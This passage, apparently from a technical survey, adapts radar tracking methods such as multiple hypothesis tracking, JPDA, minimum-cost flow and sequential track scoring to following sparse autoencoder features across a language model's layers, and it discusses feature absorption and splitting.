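Each of these can delete the correct hypothesis before the evidence for it arrives. *Forty Years of Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (2019) covers both versions that store complete explanations and track-oriented versions, which store a tree of possible continuations for each track and combine them as needed.

A tracker can use Murty's method to find the $k$ best assignments without listing all the others. The method solves the assignment problem once, then forbids one chosen pair at a time and solves the problem again. In the example, forbidding B's link to candidate 1 gives the second-best assignment, with a total of 1.10 or 1.55. Adding this method to SAE Match would take little computation, and the gap between the best and second-best totals for a small group of latents would show whether the choice was clear.

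Solving several frames as a single problem is much harder. *m-best S-D Assignment Algorithm with Application to Multitarget Tracking* (Popp, Pattipati and Bar-Shalom, 2001) describes multi-frame assignment as a practical alternative to MHT, but finding the exact optimum is NP-hard for three or more lists of detections. The paper cites unsatisfactory results for a dense problem with only 10 targets and 3 scans. Its own method approximates the $m$ best solutions in time proportional to $mSkn^3$, for $S$ lists of $n$ detections and $k$ rounds of relaxation.

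In each round, the tracker ignores some of the constraints, solves an ordinary two-list assignment, and adjusts the penalties for the constraints that the solution violates. Emami and colleagues explain that this relaxed solution gives a lower limit on the objective value being minimized, and that repairing it gives a valid assignment. The valid assignment's objective value can exceed the best possible one by at most the difference between the two solutions' values.

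### Minimum-cost flow over all layers

Minimum-cost flow also considers every frame at once, but it restricts the costs so that an exact solution is feasible. The input is a graph. Each detection becomes an entry node and an exit node, with an arc between them that can carry only one unit of flow. Other arcs link each detection to possible successors in the next frame, and every detection also has an arc from a common source and an arc to a common sink. One unit of flow from source to sink is one track. In the version that Emami and colleagues give, the costs are:

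| Arc | Cost |
|---|---|
| Starting a track at a detection | $-\log P_{\text{start}}$ |
| Including the detection | $\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the probability that it is a false alarm |
| Linking it to a detection in the next frame | $-\log P_{\text{link}}$ |
| Ending the track | $-\log P_{\text{end}}$ |

Including a detection has a negative cost if it is probably real. At the earlier upper limit of 35% clutter, the cost would be $\log(0.35/0.65) \approx -0.62$. Each reliable latent therefore lowers a path's total cost, while each unlikely link raises it. The algorithm outputs the set of paths with the lowest total cost, which it finds in polynomial time.

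Flow can use later layers to choose between latents when a track has more candidates than it needs. Suppose A is the only track, candidate 1's best successor scores 0.40, and candidate 2's scores 0.85. Nearest neighbor chooses candidate 1, which scores 0.80 against candidate 2's 0.78. Flow adds the scores over both steps and chooses candidate 2, whose path totals 1.63, compared with 1.20 for candidate 1.

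Flow cannot make the correction that MHT made at layer 14. Each cost belongs to a single link, so it cannot include a comparison between layers 12 and 14 that depends on the route between them. Given A, B and both candidates, flow returns the same pairs as the Hungarian algorithm at layer 13, however many later layers it includes. If every latent at every layer must belong to a track, the flow problem separates into an independent assignment for each pair of layers. Its only advantage is that it can leave latents out and start and end tracks. Like optimal assignment, it returns one answer with no measure of confidence.

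### When the scores are wrong

No assignment method can recover a link with a poor similarity score. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested whether decoder cosines reveal which latents affect one another. They looked in Pythia-160M for triples in which a residual latent from layer 7 and a latent from the layer-8 MLP's output jointly predict a residual latent after layer 8. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and checked whether the predicted latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

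In 88.0% of the 38,125 triples with such a strong effect, the cosine between the two residual latents and the cosine between the MLP latent and the target were both below 0.7. Both were below 0.4 in 62.1% of them. In Gemma 3 4B, both were below 0.7 in 53.6% of 12,139 strong triples, but Droste and colleagues tested only their 30,000 highest-ranked candidates in that model.

The test selects targets that the MLP changes strongly, which mostly excludes features that pass through the stream unchanged, so the 88.0% doesn't measure how often a tracker would lose features. Helping to produce a different target also doesn't make a source latent the same feature as that target. The result is more useful for finding where a concept comes from than for deciding whether it continues.

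### Computational cost and what researchers have tried

With 16,384 latents per layer, two adjacent layers have about 268 million possible latent pairs, and the 25 pairs of adjacent layers in Gemma 2 2B have 6.7 billion in total. Computing the decoder cosines for one pair of layers takes a single matrix multiplication, which a data-center GPU finishes in under a second. Storing them takes about 1.1 gigabytes.

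Activation similarities require more storage and more text. Balcells and colleagues scored about 6 billion pairs of latents on four measures, which produced roughly 100 gigabytes of scores. They could not store the 3 trillion underlying activations, so they accumulated the statistics batch by batch, then set every score below 0.1 to zero. They also needed a lot of text because most pairs were rarely active together. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs were active together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, and 86% in 10 million.

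Gating mostly saves computation in the later steps. Keeping 25 candidates for each latent, as Cao and colleagues did before computing their full distance, reduces 268 million pairs to about 410,000. The 70 or so latents active on one token at each layer form only about 5,000 pairs before gating.

A gate can also split the assignment problem into clusters of tracks, with no candidates shared between clusters. The number of steps in the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the number of latents, so a full layer takes up to 4.4 trillion steps, while a cluster of ten takes about a thousand. Giving each latent a fixed list of 25 candidates would probably still connect nearly all the latents into one cluster. A similarity threshold that leaves most latents with one or two candidates should separate them better.

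According to Suvorikova and colleagues, earlier methods match decoder weights across layers by either nearest cosine or linear assignment. Their own method, which is for SAEs at the same location, divides a latent's weight among several counterparts. The literature search found no published use of the other methods between layers.

| Method | Amount of work | Published use between layers |
|---|---|---|
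| Nearest neighbor | 268 million comparisons per pair of layers | Balcells and colleagues, with a threshold; Laptev and colleagues |
| Optimal one-to-one assignment | Up to 4.4 trillion steps per pair of layers | SAE Match |
| JPDA | 7 joint assignments for a cluster of two tracks and two candidates; 234 million for ten and ten | None found |
| MHT | Up to $k$ assignment problems at each layer to extend $k$ hypotheses, plus more to find the next $k$ best | None found |
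| Minimum-cost flow | About 10 million links across 26 layers, with 25 candidates per latent | None found |

JPDA would be the easiest of the untried methods to test, because it can start from scores that researchers already compute. They could run it on the small clusters that remain after gating, and use artificial data to check whether links given a probability of 0.55 are correct about 55% of the time.

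## Starting, pausing and ending a track, and scoring confidence in it

Association usually leaves some latents and some tracks unmatched. An unmatched latent at layer 13 could be a new feature or clutter. A track with no match there may have ended, or the SAE may have missed a feature that is still present. A tracker needs rules for telling these cases apart within a few layers.

### Counting matches

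Under the simplest rule, M-of-N, an unmatched detection opens a tentative track, and the tracker confirms it after M detections within N consecutive frames. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) uses three out of four. If V is a frame with a matching detection and X is a frame without one, the radar confirms a track after VVV, VVXV or VXVV and clears the record after VXX or VVXX. After VXVX, it drops the two oldest entries and continues from VX. A confirmed track usually ends after a fixed number of consecutive misses. *Randomized Multiple Model Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (2021) counts a scan as a miss only if the tracker has ruled out every detection for that track.

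Suppose a real feature has a match at the next layer with probability 0.8, and a spurious latent has one by chance with probability 0.05. Researchers could estimate these probabilities from repeated SAE training runs and control pairs. The three-out-of-four rule would then confirm 92% of real features and 0.74% of spurious latents. If all 16,384 latents in a dictionary were spurious, about 121 would still become tracks.

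The literature search found one study that applies an M-of-N rule to SAE latents, *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026). It applies the rule across training checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training) instead of layers. The researchers trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models. They paired latents at consecutive checkpoints with the Hungarian algorithm, accepted pairs whose activations correlated at 0.5 or higher, and called a latent persistent if it was stable in at least four of the last six checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, 51 latents were persistent. Removing all of them at once raised the model's loss by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for a similar group with shorter records, although the confidence intervals overlap. In Pythia-410M the increases were 0.52 and 0.14, and the intervals do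 not overlap.

Persistence therefore seems to identify latents that affect the model's performance, but they may not be the ones a safety researcher wants. In Pythia-160M, nearly all the damage came from removing 19 latents that were hard to interpret, many of which respond to broken characters and fragments of text encoding. Removing the other 32, which had clearer meanings, changed the loss by about 0.001.

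*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) gives another reason to be careful about favoring long-lived tracks. The paper studied Geneformer, an 18-layer model of gene activity, and found that only 2–3% of latents at any layer matched one at the adjacent layer. Of the latents from layer 0, 98.2% were present in three layers or fewer, and 59.6% of these short-lived latents had a biological annotation, compared with 3.7% of the longer-lived ones. A strict M-of-N rule would have discarded most of the annotated latents. However, the study compared decoder directions across layers, so drift shared by all features could make lifetimes look shorter than they are.

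### The track score

Counting gives a barely acceptable match the same weight as a near-perfect one. It also doesn't take into account how often matches occur by chance. The track score does both. Orguner, in *Target Tracking*, a university lecture, defines it as the logarithm of the odds that a sequence of detections comes from one real target and not from false alarms. If the tracker records only whether each layer gives a match (a hit) or not (a miss), the score changes at each layer by

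$$\Delta S = \ln\frac{P_D}{P_C} \ \text{ after a hit}, \qquad \Delta S = \ln\frac{1-P_D}{1-P_C} \ \text{ after a miss}$$

where $P_D$ is the detection probability and $P_C$ the probability of a chance match. With 0.8 and 0.05, a hit adds $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$, and a miss subtracts 1.56.

The tracker compares the running total with two thresholds from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Let $a$ be the acceptable rate of confirming false tracks and $b$ the acceptable rate of deleting real ones. The tracker confirms or deletes the track when

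$$S \ge \ln\frac{1-b}{a} \quad \text{(confirm)}, \qquad S \le \ln\frac{b}{1-a} \quad \text{(delete)}$$

and otherwise waits for the next layer. For $a = 1\%$ and $b = 5\%$, the thresholds are 4.55 and −2.99. The score starts from zero at the first detection, which doesn't count as a hit.

| Following layers | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hit, hit | 5.55 | Confirm |
| Miss, miss | −3.12 | Delete |
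| Hit, miss | 1.21 | Wait |
| Hit, miss, hit | 3.99 | Wait |
| Hit, miss, hit, hit | 6.76 | Confirm |

*SPRT-Based track confirmation and rejection* (Li, Li and Jilkov, 2002) states that no other test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) reaches a decision faster. In this example, the SPRT confirms 96% of real features and 0.33% of spurious latents, so it confirms more real features and fewer spurious latents than the three-out-of-four rule.

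A false-confirmation rate that is acceptable for one track can be too high for a whole dictionary. Across 16,384 spurious latents, two chance hits in a row would occur about $16{,}384 \times 0.05^2 \approx 41$ times, and slower sequences such as hit, miss, hit, hit would bring the total to about 54. If only 35% of the latents were spurious, which was the earlier upper limit, each starting layer would still produce about 19 false tracks. *A linear algorithm for multi-target tracking in the context of possibility theory* (2018) describes the same problem in a simulation with a detection probability of 0.8 and an average of ten false detections per step in a 20-meter interval. These false detections are likely to form consistent paths over at least a few steps.

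Limiting the expected number of false tracks to one would require $a = 1/16{,}384$, which raises the upper threshold to 9.65. A track would then need four hits in a row after its first detection, so no feature that lasts fewer than five layers could pass. This would rule out most of the latents in the Geneformer study.

Using the quality of each match reduces the number of layers needed. Suppose that 60% of real features have a close match (cosine above 0.9) and another 20% have a weak one (0.7 to 0.9), compared with 1% and 4% of spurious latents. The totals are still 80% and 5%, but a close match now adds $\ln 60 \approx 4.09$ to the track's score and a weak one only $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. A close match and a weak one together confirm a track, but two weak matches no longer do.

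The starting score can also reflect how common clutter is. Orguner's formula uses the logarithm of the ratio of the new-target rate to the false-alarm rate. If 65% of new latents are real, the score starts at 0.62, and deletion takes three misses instead of two. If only 5% are real, it starts at −2.94, just above the deletion threshold, and a single miss deletes the track even if the feature is real.

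Confirmation delays matter less when tracking offline. Once a track is confirmed at layer 14, the tracker can move its start back to layer 12, where it was first detected. But a track that begins in either of the last two layers cannot collect two more hits, so the tracker should report it as undecided.

### When errors repeat from layer to layer

Adding the scores is valid only if hits at one layer are independent of hits at the next, given whether the track is real or spurious. Neighboring layers don't satisfy this condition because their residual streams contain much of the same information, and their SAEs usually train on the same text and may start from the same weights. An artifact that produces a spurious latent at layer 12 can therefore produce a similar one at layer 13. Misses can repeat too, because a feature that is rare in the training text is hard for every SAE to learn.

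Suppose a spurious latent that has had one chance hit has a 50% probability of another, while real features still match 80% of the time. The second hit then adds only $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ instead of 2.77. The total after two hits is 3.24, below the confirmation threshold, and the track needs five hits to reach it. Scoring the hits as independent would confirm the track after two and predict 41 false tracks among 16,384 spurious latents, when the true number would be about 410.

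Repeated misses make real tracks end too soon. If the SAE at layer 14 has a 60% probability of missing a feature that the SAE at layer 13 missed, the second miss should subtract only 0.46 from the track's score. Two misses then bring the score to −2.02 instead of −3.12, and −2.02 isn't low enough to delete the track.

The baseline for chance matches matters for the same reason. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares the similarity of features between layers 0 and 1 with that of random pairs of vectors. The similarity was 10.7 standard deviations above the random average for features that respond to a single token, and 4.0 above it for features with several meanings. These results show that the similarities are not random. However, random vectors have neither training text nor a residual stream in common, so this baseline underestimates how often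 a spurious latent would find a match.

With contrast directions, a match adds almost nothing to a track's confidence score. Gangloff's vectors from randomly chosen texts drifted as smoothly across layers as those for real concepts, so a chance match is nearly as likely as a real one.

A researcher can measure the false-confirmation rate instead of deriving it from a formula. *A Computationally Efficient Likelihood Approximation for Target Tracking in Time-Varying Multipath Channels* (2026) runs a tracker in many simulations with a target and many without, and measures the share of each in which the tracker confirms a track. For layers, the "no target" runs could start from latents that almost never recur across seeds. Counting how often these latents have matches for two, three or four layers in a row would account for the dependence between layers, which shuffling the pairs would remove.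 The estimate would be somewhat too high, because some of these latents are real features that SAEs rarely detect.

The detection probability is also uncertain because it varies by layer and latent. Kennedy (2014), in *Powerful Test Statistic for Track Management in Clutter*, proposes a score that doesn't require knowing this probability in advance, and this score could suit dictionaries trained only once.

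### Existence probability

The plain score is slow to end long tracks. After ten hits the score is 27.7, and only 20 misses in a row would bring it down to the deletion threshold of −2.99. A 26-layer model doesn't have enough layers left for that, so the track could never be deleted. Orguner lists three repairs: adding up only the most recent frames, shrinking the old score at each step, or deleting a track when its score has dropped a set amount below its maximum. For example, the last method could delete any track whose score has fallen 3.12 below its maximum, which is the drop from two misses.

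Integrated probabilistic data association solves the problem differently, by allowing for the possibility that the target disappears between frames. The filter keeps a probability $r$ that the target exists. At each frame, it first multiplies this by a survival probability $P_S$, as in *Pedestrian Tracking by Probabilistic Data Association and Correspondence Embeddings* (2019), and then updates the odds with the new detections:

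$$r^- = P_S\,r, \qquad \frac{r}{1-r} = L\,\frac{r^-}{1-r^-}, \qquad L = 1 - P_DP_G + P_D\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\lambda}$$

Here $P_G$ is the probability that the correct detection falls inside the gate, $g_i$ measures how well candidate $i$ fits the forecast, and $\lambda$ is the clutter density. The sum covers every candidate in the gate, so the filter can update its confidence without choosing one. *The Integrated Probabilistic Data Association Filter Adapted to Lie Groups* (2021) calls this soft association and describes it as a good balance between robustness to clutter and the amount of computation required. In the hit-or-miss example, $L$ is 16 after a hit and 0.21 after a miss.

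With a survival probability of 0.95 per layer, a track that has had ten hits declines as follows.

| Misses in a row | Plain score | Existence probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.7 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 26.2 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 24.6 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 21.5 | 0.02 |

The long record no longer protects the track from being dropped, because at every layer there is a 5% chance that the feature has ended. This probability also has to be estimated, and the turnover that Balcells and colleagues measured in GPT-2 is a doubtful basis for it because it depended on a strict matching threshold.

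*Hybrid Poisson and multi-Bernoulli filters* (2012) sets a new track's starting probability to the rate of new targets divided by the combined rate of new targets and false alarms. If 35% of new latents are false alarms, the track starts at 0.65.

Radar settings would delete tracks too slowly for a network. *Histogram-Probabilistic Multi-Hypothesis Tracking with Integrated Target Existence* (2025) uses a survival probability of 0.98, confirms tracks above 0.5 and deletes them below 0.000001. With the detection and chance-match probabilities from our example, these settings would delete a well-established track only after 12 misses in a row, which is nearly half the layers of Gemma 2 2B.

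### Whether a track is real and whether it is the same feature

The score and the existence probability both measure whether a track's detections come from real features, not whether they all come from the same feature. If a tracker jumps from one real feature to another, the new latent still counts as a hit, and the score continues to rise.

Suppose each link in a track has a 95% probability of being correct, independently of the others. After ten layers, the probability that every link is correct is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, while the track score is 27.7. Tracks A and B from the assignment example show the same difference in a single step. Both tracks almost certainly continued, but there were nearly even odds on which latent belonged to which track, because the two possible pairings had probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45.

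A tracker for features should therefore report both an existence probability and an identity probability. The existence probability at layer 20 helps a researcher decide whether a latent is worth studying. The identity probability is specific to a pair of layers, such as 12 and 20, and a researcher needs it before transferring a label like "refusal" from one to the other. JPDA gives an identity probability for each link. MHT can give one for the whole path by summing the probabilities of all hypotheses in which the latent at layer 20 leads back to the one at layer 12.

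### Feature flow in Gemma 2 2B

The flow graphs of Laptev and colleagues include the most developed published method for deciding where a feature begins. Their starting point is a latent in the residual stream after a layer. They compare its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ with every latent in three other SAEs, trained on the residual stream before the layer (R), the output of the MLP (M) and the output of the attention block (A). Each SAE receives the score of its best match:

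$$s^{(P)} = \max_k\, \mathbf{d}^\top\mathbf{d}^{(P)}_k, \qquad P \in \{R, M, A\}$$

The method works backward because the aim is to find where a feature came from. Laptev and colleagues trained their own attention SAEs, since the Gemma Scope ones take a vector of a different size as input. The three scores define four classes, and the cutoffs for "high" and "low" vary by layer.

| Previous residual stream | MLP or attention | Class | Equivalent in a tracker |
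|---|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Translated | The track continues |
| High | At least one high | Processed | The track continues, with a change |
| Low | At least one high | Newborn | A new track starts |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained | A missed detection, clutter, or a start with no visible source |

Checking the MLP and attention outputs gives this method an advantage over radar. An SAE on the MLP may detect a feature as the MLP writes it, whereas radar cannot observe an aircraft being built. A low score for the previous residual stream is weaker evidence that a feature is new, because a feature that the SAE there missed may look newborn or unexplained.

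#### Where features come from at each depth

Laptev and colleagues tested the classes against activations on web text, children's stories, mathematical text and Python code, using 250 samples from each and five tokens per sample. For every active latent in the residual stream, they recorded which of its three best-matching predecessors were active on the same token. This gives eight possible groups, including "From nowhere", in which none of the predecessors is active.

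"From nowhere" was the largest group in Gemma. Laptev and colleagues suggest that sporadic activations or matching errors may explain it. The proportions changed with depth:

- In layers 0–5, "From nowhere" and the previous residual stream dominated, with much uncertainty.
- In layers 6–15, the proportions were fairly stable.
- In layers 16–25, more latents came from the previous stream alone. The share that came only from the MLP declined after layer 18, which suggests that fewer new features form late in the model.

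SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar pattern, with boundaries after layers 8 and 16. Attention was a much more common source in Llama, so its small role in Gemma may be partly due to the attention SAEs that Laptev and colleagues trained themselves.

One latent can belong to different groups on different tokens. For example, latents that came from attention alone in one context had a 45% probability of also having an active predecessor in the residual stream in another context. A probability for each group therefore describes a latent's origin better than a single label does. A tracker that follows the whole dictionary would need to average over many tokens before marking a birth.

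#### Deactivation tests

To test whether a matched predecessor has a causal effect on a later latent, Laptev and colleagues removed the predecessor's contribution from the activation vector and checked whether the later latent switched off. They ran the test on five tokens from each of 35 texts, at layers 6, 12 and 18. They also measured the relative drop in the later latent's activation, $1 - z_{\text{new}}/z_{\text{old}}$, which is 1 when the latent switches off.

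Removing the best match worked much better than removing a random one from the top five. Removing a single predecessor had a smaller effect when others were also active, and switching the latent off usually required removing all of them. Many latents stayed active even then, so they must have had causes that the matching missed, such as information from other tokens or combinations of features.

The test favors predecessors whose directions are similar to the later latent's, whether or not they are the same feature. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.9, removing the predecessor also subtracts 90% of its strength from the stream along the later direction, and the residual connection carries that change forward. A successful test shows that the later latent depends on that component of the stream, but the predecessor could still be a different feature with a similar direction.

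#### Steering with a flow graph

Laptev and colleagues also used the graphs to steer the model. To suppress scientific topics, they chose ten latents related to physics, built a flow graph from each, and kept only the on-topic latents. They gave the model a prompt about problems in theoretical physics and had GPT-4o mini rate the output for topic and coherence. Intervening on latents from the graphs at several layers suppressed the topic better than intervening on the original ten, and the result depended less on the exact steering strength. Multi-layer steering could also strengthen a topic, but it often made the text less coherent.

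The baseline used fewer latents, so some of the improvement may come from intervening on more latents. Comparing the graph with an equal number of on-topic latents chosen by their descriptions would separate the effect of the graph from the effect of the number of latents.

#### Tracks that change their meaning

It is hard to decide where a track begins, as shown by the graph that starts from latent 14548 at layer 24, which responds to particle physics. Up to layer 6, the graph's latents concern experiments and abstract particle physics. The latent at layer 7 scores only 0.30 with its residual-stream predecessor, a latent for dark matter, but 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and measurements. At layer 17, the corresponding scores are 0.48 and 0.79, and the meaning shifts toward gauge theory. Laptev and colleagues interpret both layers as points where the MLP added something to an existing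 feature.

In another steering experiment, they cut their graphs wherever the score with the previous stream fell below 0.5. That cutoff would divide the physics graph into three tracks, with new tracks starting at layers 7 and 17. Under their class definitions, a score of 0.30 also looks more like a birth than like processing. A tracker could keep the whole graph as a record of related features and give each part its own identity.

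In another graph, a layer-12 latent for mentions of London traces back to earlier latents about fashion. A separate group had already found that steering strongly with the London latent produced text about fashion shows and art exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues conclude that the latent inherited meaning from its predecessors. The steering result supports a connection between London and fashion, but treating the latents as one feature would be an identity switch.

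### Gaps in a track

When a confirmed track gets no match, a tracker usually "coasts" by moving the forecast ahead without updating it. The uncertainty grows with each miss, so the gate widens. In the earlier constructed example, the expected cosine of a correct match falls from 0.93 at the next layer to 0.89 after one missed layer and 0.81 after three. Correcting for the drift that features share would slow this decline.

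A wider gate also lets in more wrong candidates. If the probability of a chance match rises from 0.05 to 0.15, a hit after the gap adds 1.67 to the score instead of 2.77. Orguner suggests ending a track when its gate grows too large, because the forecast then no longer narrows down where the object could be.

The existence formula shows how quickly confidence falls. Suppose a feature certainly exists at layer 12, the SAEs miss it for several layers, and then a match appears. With the same probabilities as before, including 0.95 for survival and a fixed 0.05 for chance matches, the probability that the match is the old feature is:

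| Layers missed | Probability that the old feature has returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 5 | 7% |

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that misses at different layers are independent. If a feature missed at one layer has a 60% probability of being missed at the next, the figure for four missed layers rises from 28% to 82%. A tracker that wrongly assumed independence would split many continuous features into two tracks.

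After the tracker has ended a track, it can still re-identify the feature by comparing new tracks with ended ones. Activation patterns are better suited to this than directions, because comparing them doesn't require a motion model. But comparing 1,000 new tracks with 16,384 ended ones involves about 16 million pairs, so even a false-match rate of one in a million would wrongly match about 16 pairs.

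An interpretability researcher can also go back and inspect the gap, which a radar operator cannot do with an old scan. The researcher can use the stored activations from the layer where the feature is missing to train another SAE, or to test whether a linear classifier can predict the tokens on which the feature is active. If it can, the layer still contains the information, and the gap probably comes from the SAE.

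### Concepts that peak more than once

Two studies suggest that concepts can become prominent, fade, and become prominent again. Henry measures how well each layer separates texts that express a concept from texts that do not:

$$D_\ell = \frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_A - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B\right)}}$$

Separation is the distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the typical spread within a group. Henry plots it over depth and splits the curve at the low points between peaks into segments called concept allocation zones. Across 35 models and seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, a concept had an average of 2.20 zones per model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the separation of texts by temporal order peaks at layers 4 and 12.

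These figures come from the second version of the paper, from August 2026, which corrects and retracts parts of the May version. The May version gave the average as 3.4 zones. It also described an abrupt transition, at the low points, between two ways of encoding a concept. Henry withdrew that claim after a later check found no reliable link between those points and changes of direction. The May version reported one of the framework's seven predictions as supported and another as partly supported, but the August version confirms none of them.

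The zones cover every layer by construction, so a low point between two of them is not a gap in a track. A dip of only 3% of the highest peak is enough to separate two zones, and the concept can remain clearly readable throughout, so two zones are poor evidence for two features.

The directions don't show whether the two peaks are one feature or two, either. The cosines of 0.12–0.41 between shallow and deep peaks may partly reflect steady turning. At Gangloff's rate, a direction would fall to a cosine of 0.39 with its starting direction over the eight layers between the peaks in Pythia-1.4B. Henry also tested whether shallow peaks reflect individual words and deep ones reflect meaning in context, which would have favored two features. The directions at both peaks were almost perpendicular to the vectors of related words, with no difference between shallow and deep.

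In Pythia-1.4B, removing the concept's direction at the shallow peak reduced the separation by 46.5%, and removing it at the deep peak reduced the separation by 77.5%. Both peaks therefore matter by this measure, but Henry warns that the measure is partly circular, because removing a direction that separates two groups automatically reduces their separation at that layer.

### Concepts that seem to disappear and return

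Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report a more pronounced gap in Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers. They trained SAEs at several layers on exam questions and applied each one to the activations of all the other layers. Latents from layers 0 and 2 were often active in the first layers, mostly silent in the middle, and partly active again at the end. Latents from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near their own layers. Latents for history and business went silent after the third block and returned sharply at the last one, while latents for philosophy stayed faintly active until about block 11.

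Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the network hides information about words during its main computation and restores it for the output. Drift could also explain why the information seems to disappear and return, because they applied each SAE to other layers without correcting for it. A feature's direction could turn away from the original and later turn back while the feature remained present. Their comparison of whole activation vectors is consistent with this, since it shows that the middle layers form a block separate from the first and last layers.

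Their SAEs also allow only one active latent per question. If the middle layers' activations share a large component, the same few latents could be the only ones active across all questions, even if the model still represented the subject. The SAEs are also small, with 512 latents, only 211 of which were ever active in training.

Even when a direction really does reappear in a later layer, it might not represent the same feature. The first layers represent the token the model has just read, and the last layers prepare the token it will produce. A direction related to the word "bank" could serve both purposes, and a tracker that relied on direction alone would join the two features into one track.

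### One track or two

A long gap between detections is evidence for two tracks rather than one, because if misses are independent, the probability that one feature went undetected for 30 layers is close to zero. But the gap could also mean that the detector doesn't work in the middle layers. We can decide better by testing both whether the information can be read from the layers in the gap and whether removing the early feature also removes the later one.

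| Readable in the gap | Early removal removes the later feature | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One track with missed detections |
| Yes | No | Uncertain: the model may have computed the feature again, or may have compensated for the removal |
| No | Yes | Two linked tracks: the information changed form or passed through another token |
| No | No | Two tracks |

The case in the third row can occur in a transformer because attention can copy information to another token and bring it back later. A tracker that follows only one token position would record a gap even though the information stayed in the network. The table also depends on the classifier being able to detect any information present in the gap, and a linear classifier might miss information encoded nonlinearly.

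Sawmya and colleagues call their study mainly descriptive and include no removal test, so the evidence doesn't show whether their early and late features are one track or two. The same is true of Henry's peaks. Until someone runs both tests, it is safer for the tracker to output two linked tracks, with a probability attached to the link. A researcher can merge linked tracks later, but if the tracker merges them immediately, a label from layer 2 will carry over to layer 36 with no sign that the connection was a guess.

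## Why one feature becomes several

In GPT-2, Balcells and colleagues linked a layer-2 latent for "evidence" in many contexts to a layer-4 latent for court evidence. Layers 3 and 4 may have computed which kind of evidence the text was about. Or the model's representation may not have changed, and the layer-4 SAE may just have a narrower latent for the same information. A matching algorithm cannot use similarity scores to distinguish these cases. The table adds two further explanations and uses an invented feature for animals to show how all four can look like a split or a merge.

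| Cause | Apparent split | Apparent merge | Has the model changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model computes something new | Layer 13 uses context to separate pets from wild animals | Layer 13 combines separate features for pets and wild animals | Yes |
| One dictionary is finer than the other | One latent for animals at layer 12, three for dogs, birds and fish at layer 13 | The same, with the layers reversed | No |
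| Absorption | The animal latent goes silent on elephants, and an elephant latent covers them | The new elephant latent matches both the old elephant latent and the old animal latent | No |
| The feature has several dimensions, and each dictionary cuts it differently | Each old latent has two close matches | Each new latent has two close matches | No |

The second cause is feature splitting, in which several latents each cover some of one feature's cases. In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate in some cases, where more specific latents activate instead.

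The fourth cause is that SAEs at different layers can divide the same continuous feature at different points. Suppose a layer represents the time of day as a position on a circle, and its SAE covers the circle with eight latents, 45 degrees apart. If the next layer's SAE also learns eight latents but places them half a step further round, each old latent has a cosine of 0.92 with two new ones, and vice versa. With a gate of 0.7, all eight latents seem to split and merge at once, although the circle is unchanged. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) mention a real circular feature from earlier work, in which a cluster of GPT-2 latents traces out a cycle for the days of the week.

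### Why an SAE gains by silencing the general latent

Suppose the residual stream contains a unit vector $\mathbf{a}$ whenever the text mentions an animal. When the animal is an elephant, it also contains a perpendicular unit vector $\mathbf{e}$. An SAE can represent this exactly in two ways.

| Text | Separate latents for $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ | Elephant latent absorbs $\mathbf{a}$ |
|---|---|---|
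| A cat | Animal latent at 1 | Animal latent at 1 |
| An elephant | Animal latent at 1, elephant latent at 1 | Elephant latent at 1.41 |

In the second column, the elephant latent's decoder direction is $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{e})/\sqrt{2}$, so this latent supplies both parts by itself. The reconstruction is equally good, but the SAE uses one latent on elephants instead of two, and the sum of the activations falls from 2 to 1.41. Training favors both reductions. Every elephant is an animal, so the animal latent can stay off on elephants without making the reconstruction worse.

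*C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) proves that this preference holds for the two usual ways of enforcing sparsity. When an SAE is trained with a penalty on the sum of activations, even partial absorption helps. If the elephant latent absorbs half of the animal component, for example, the sum is $0.5 + \sqrt{0.5^2 + 1} \approx 1.62$. When an SAE has a fixed budget of active latents, absorption helps only if the general latent becomes completely inactive, which frees a place for another latent.

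Absorption depends on a hierarchy between features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), who named the phenomenon in *A is for Absorption*, trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made feature 1, present in 5% of samples, occur only together with feature 0, present in 25%. The latent for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 acquired a component of feature 0. With features of equal strength, as in this experiment, absorption lowers the average number of active latents for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25.

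Splitting follows from the same incentive. If the dictionary is large enough to include a latent for every common animal, each of these latents can absorb the animal direction, until the general animal latent has no inputs left to activate on. The concept "animal" then has no latent of its own, though its direction is still part of every specific latent. In a smaller dictionary, rare animals have no latents of their own, so the general latent still activates for them, but not for animals whose own latents have absorbed the direction.

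### How a split or a gap affects the similarity scores

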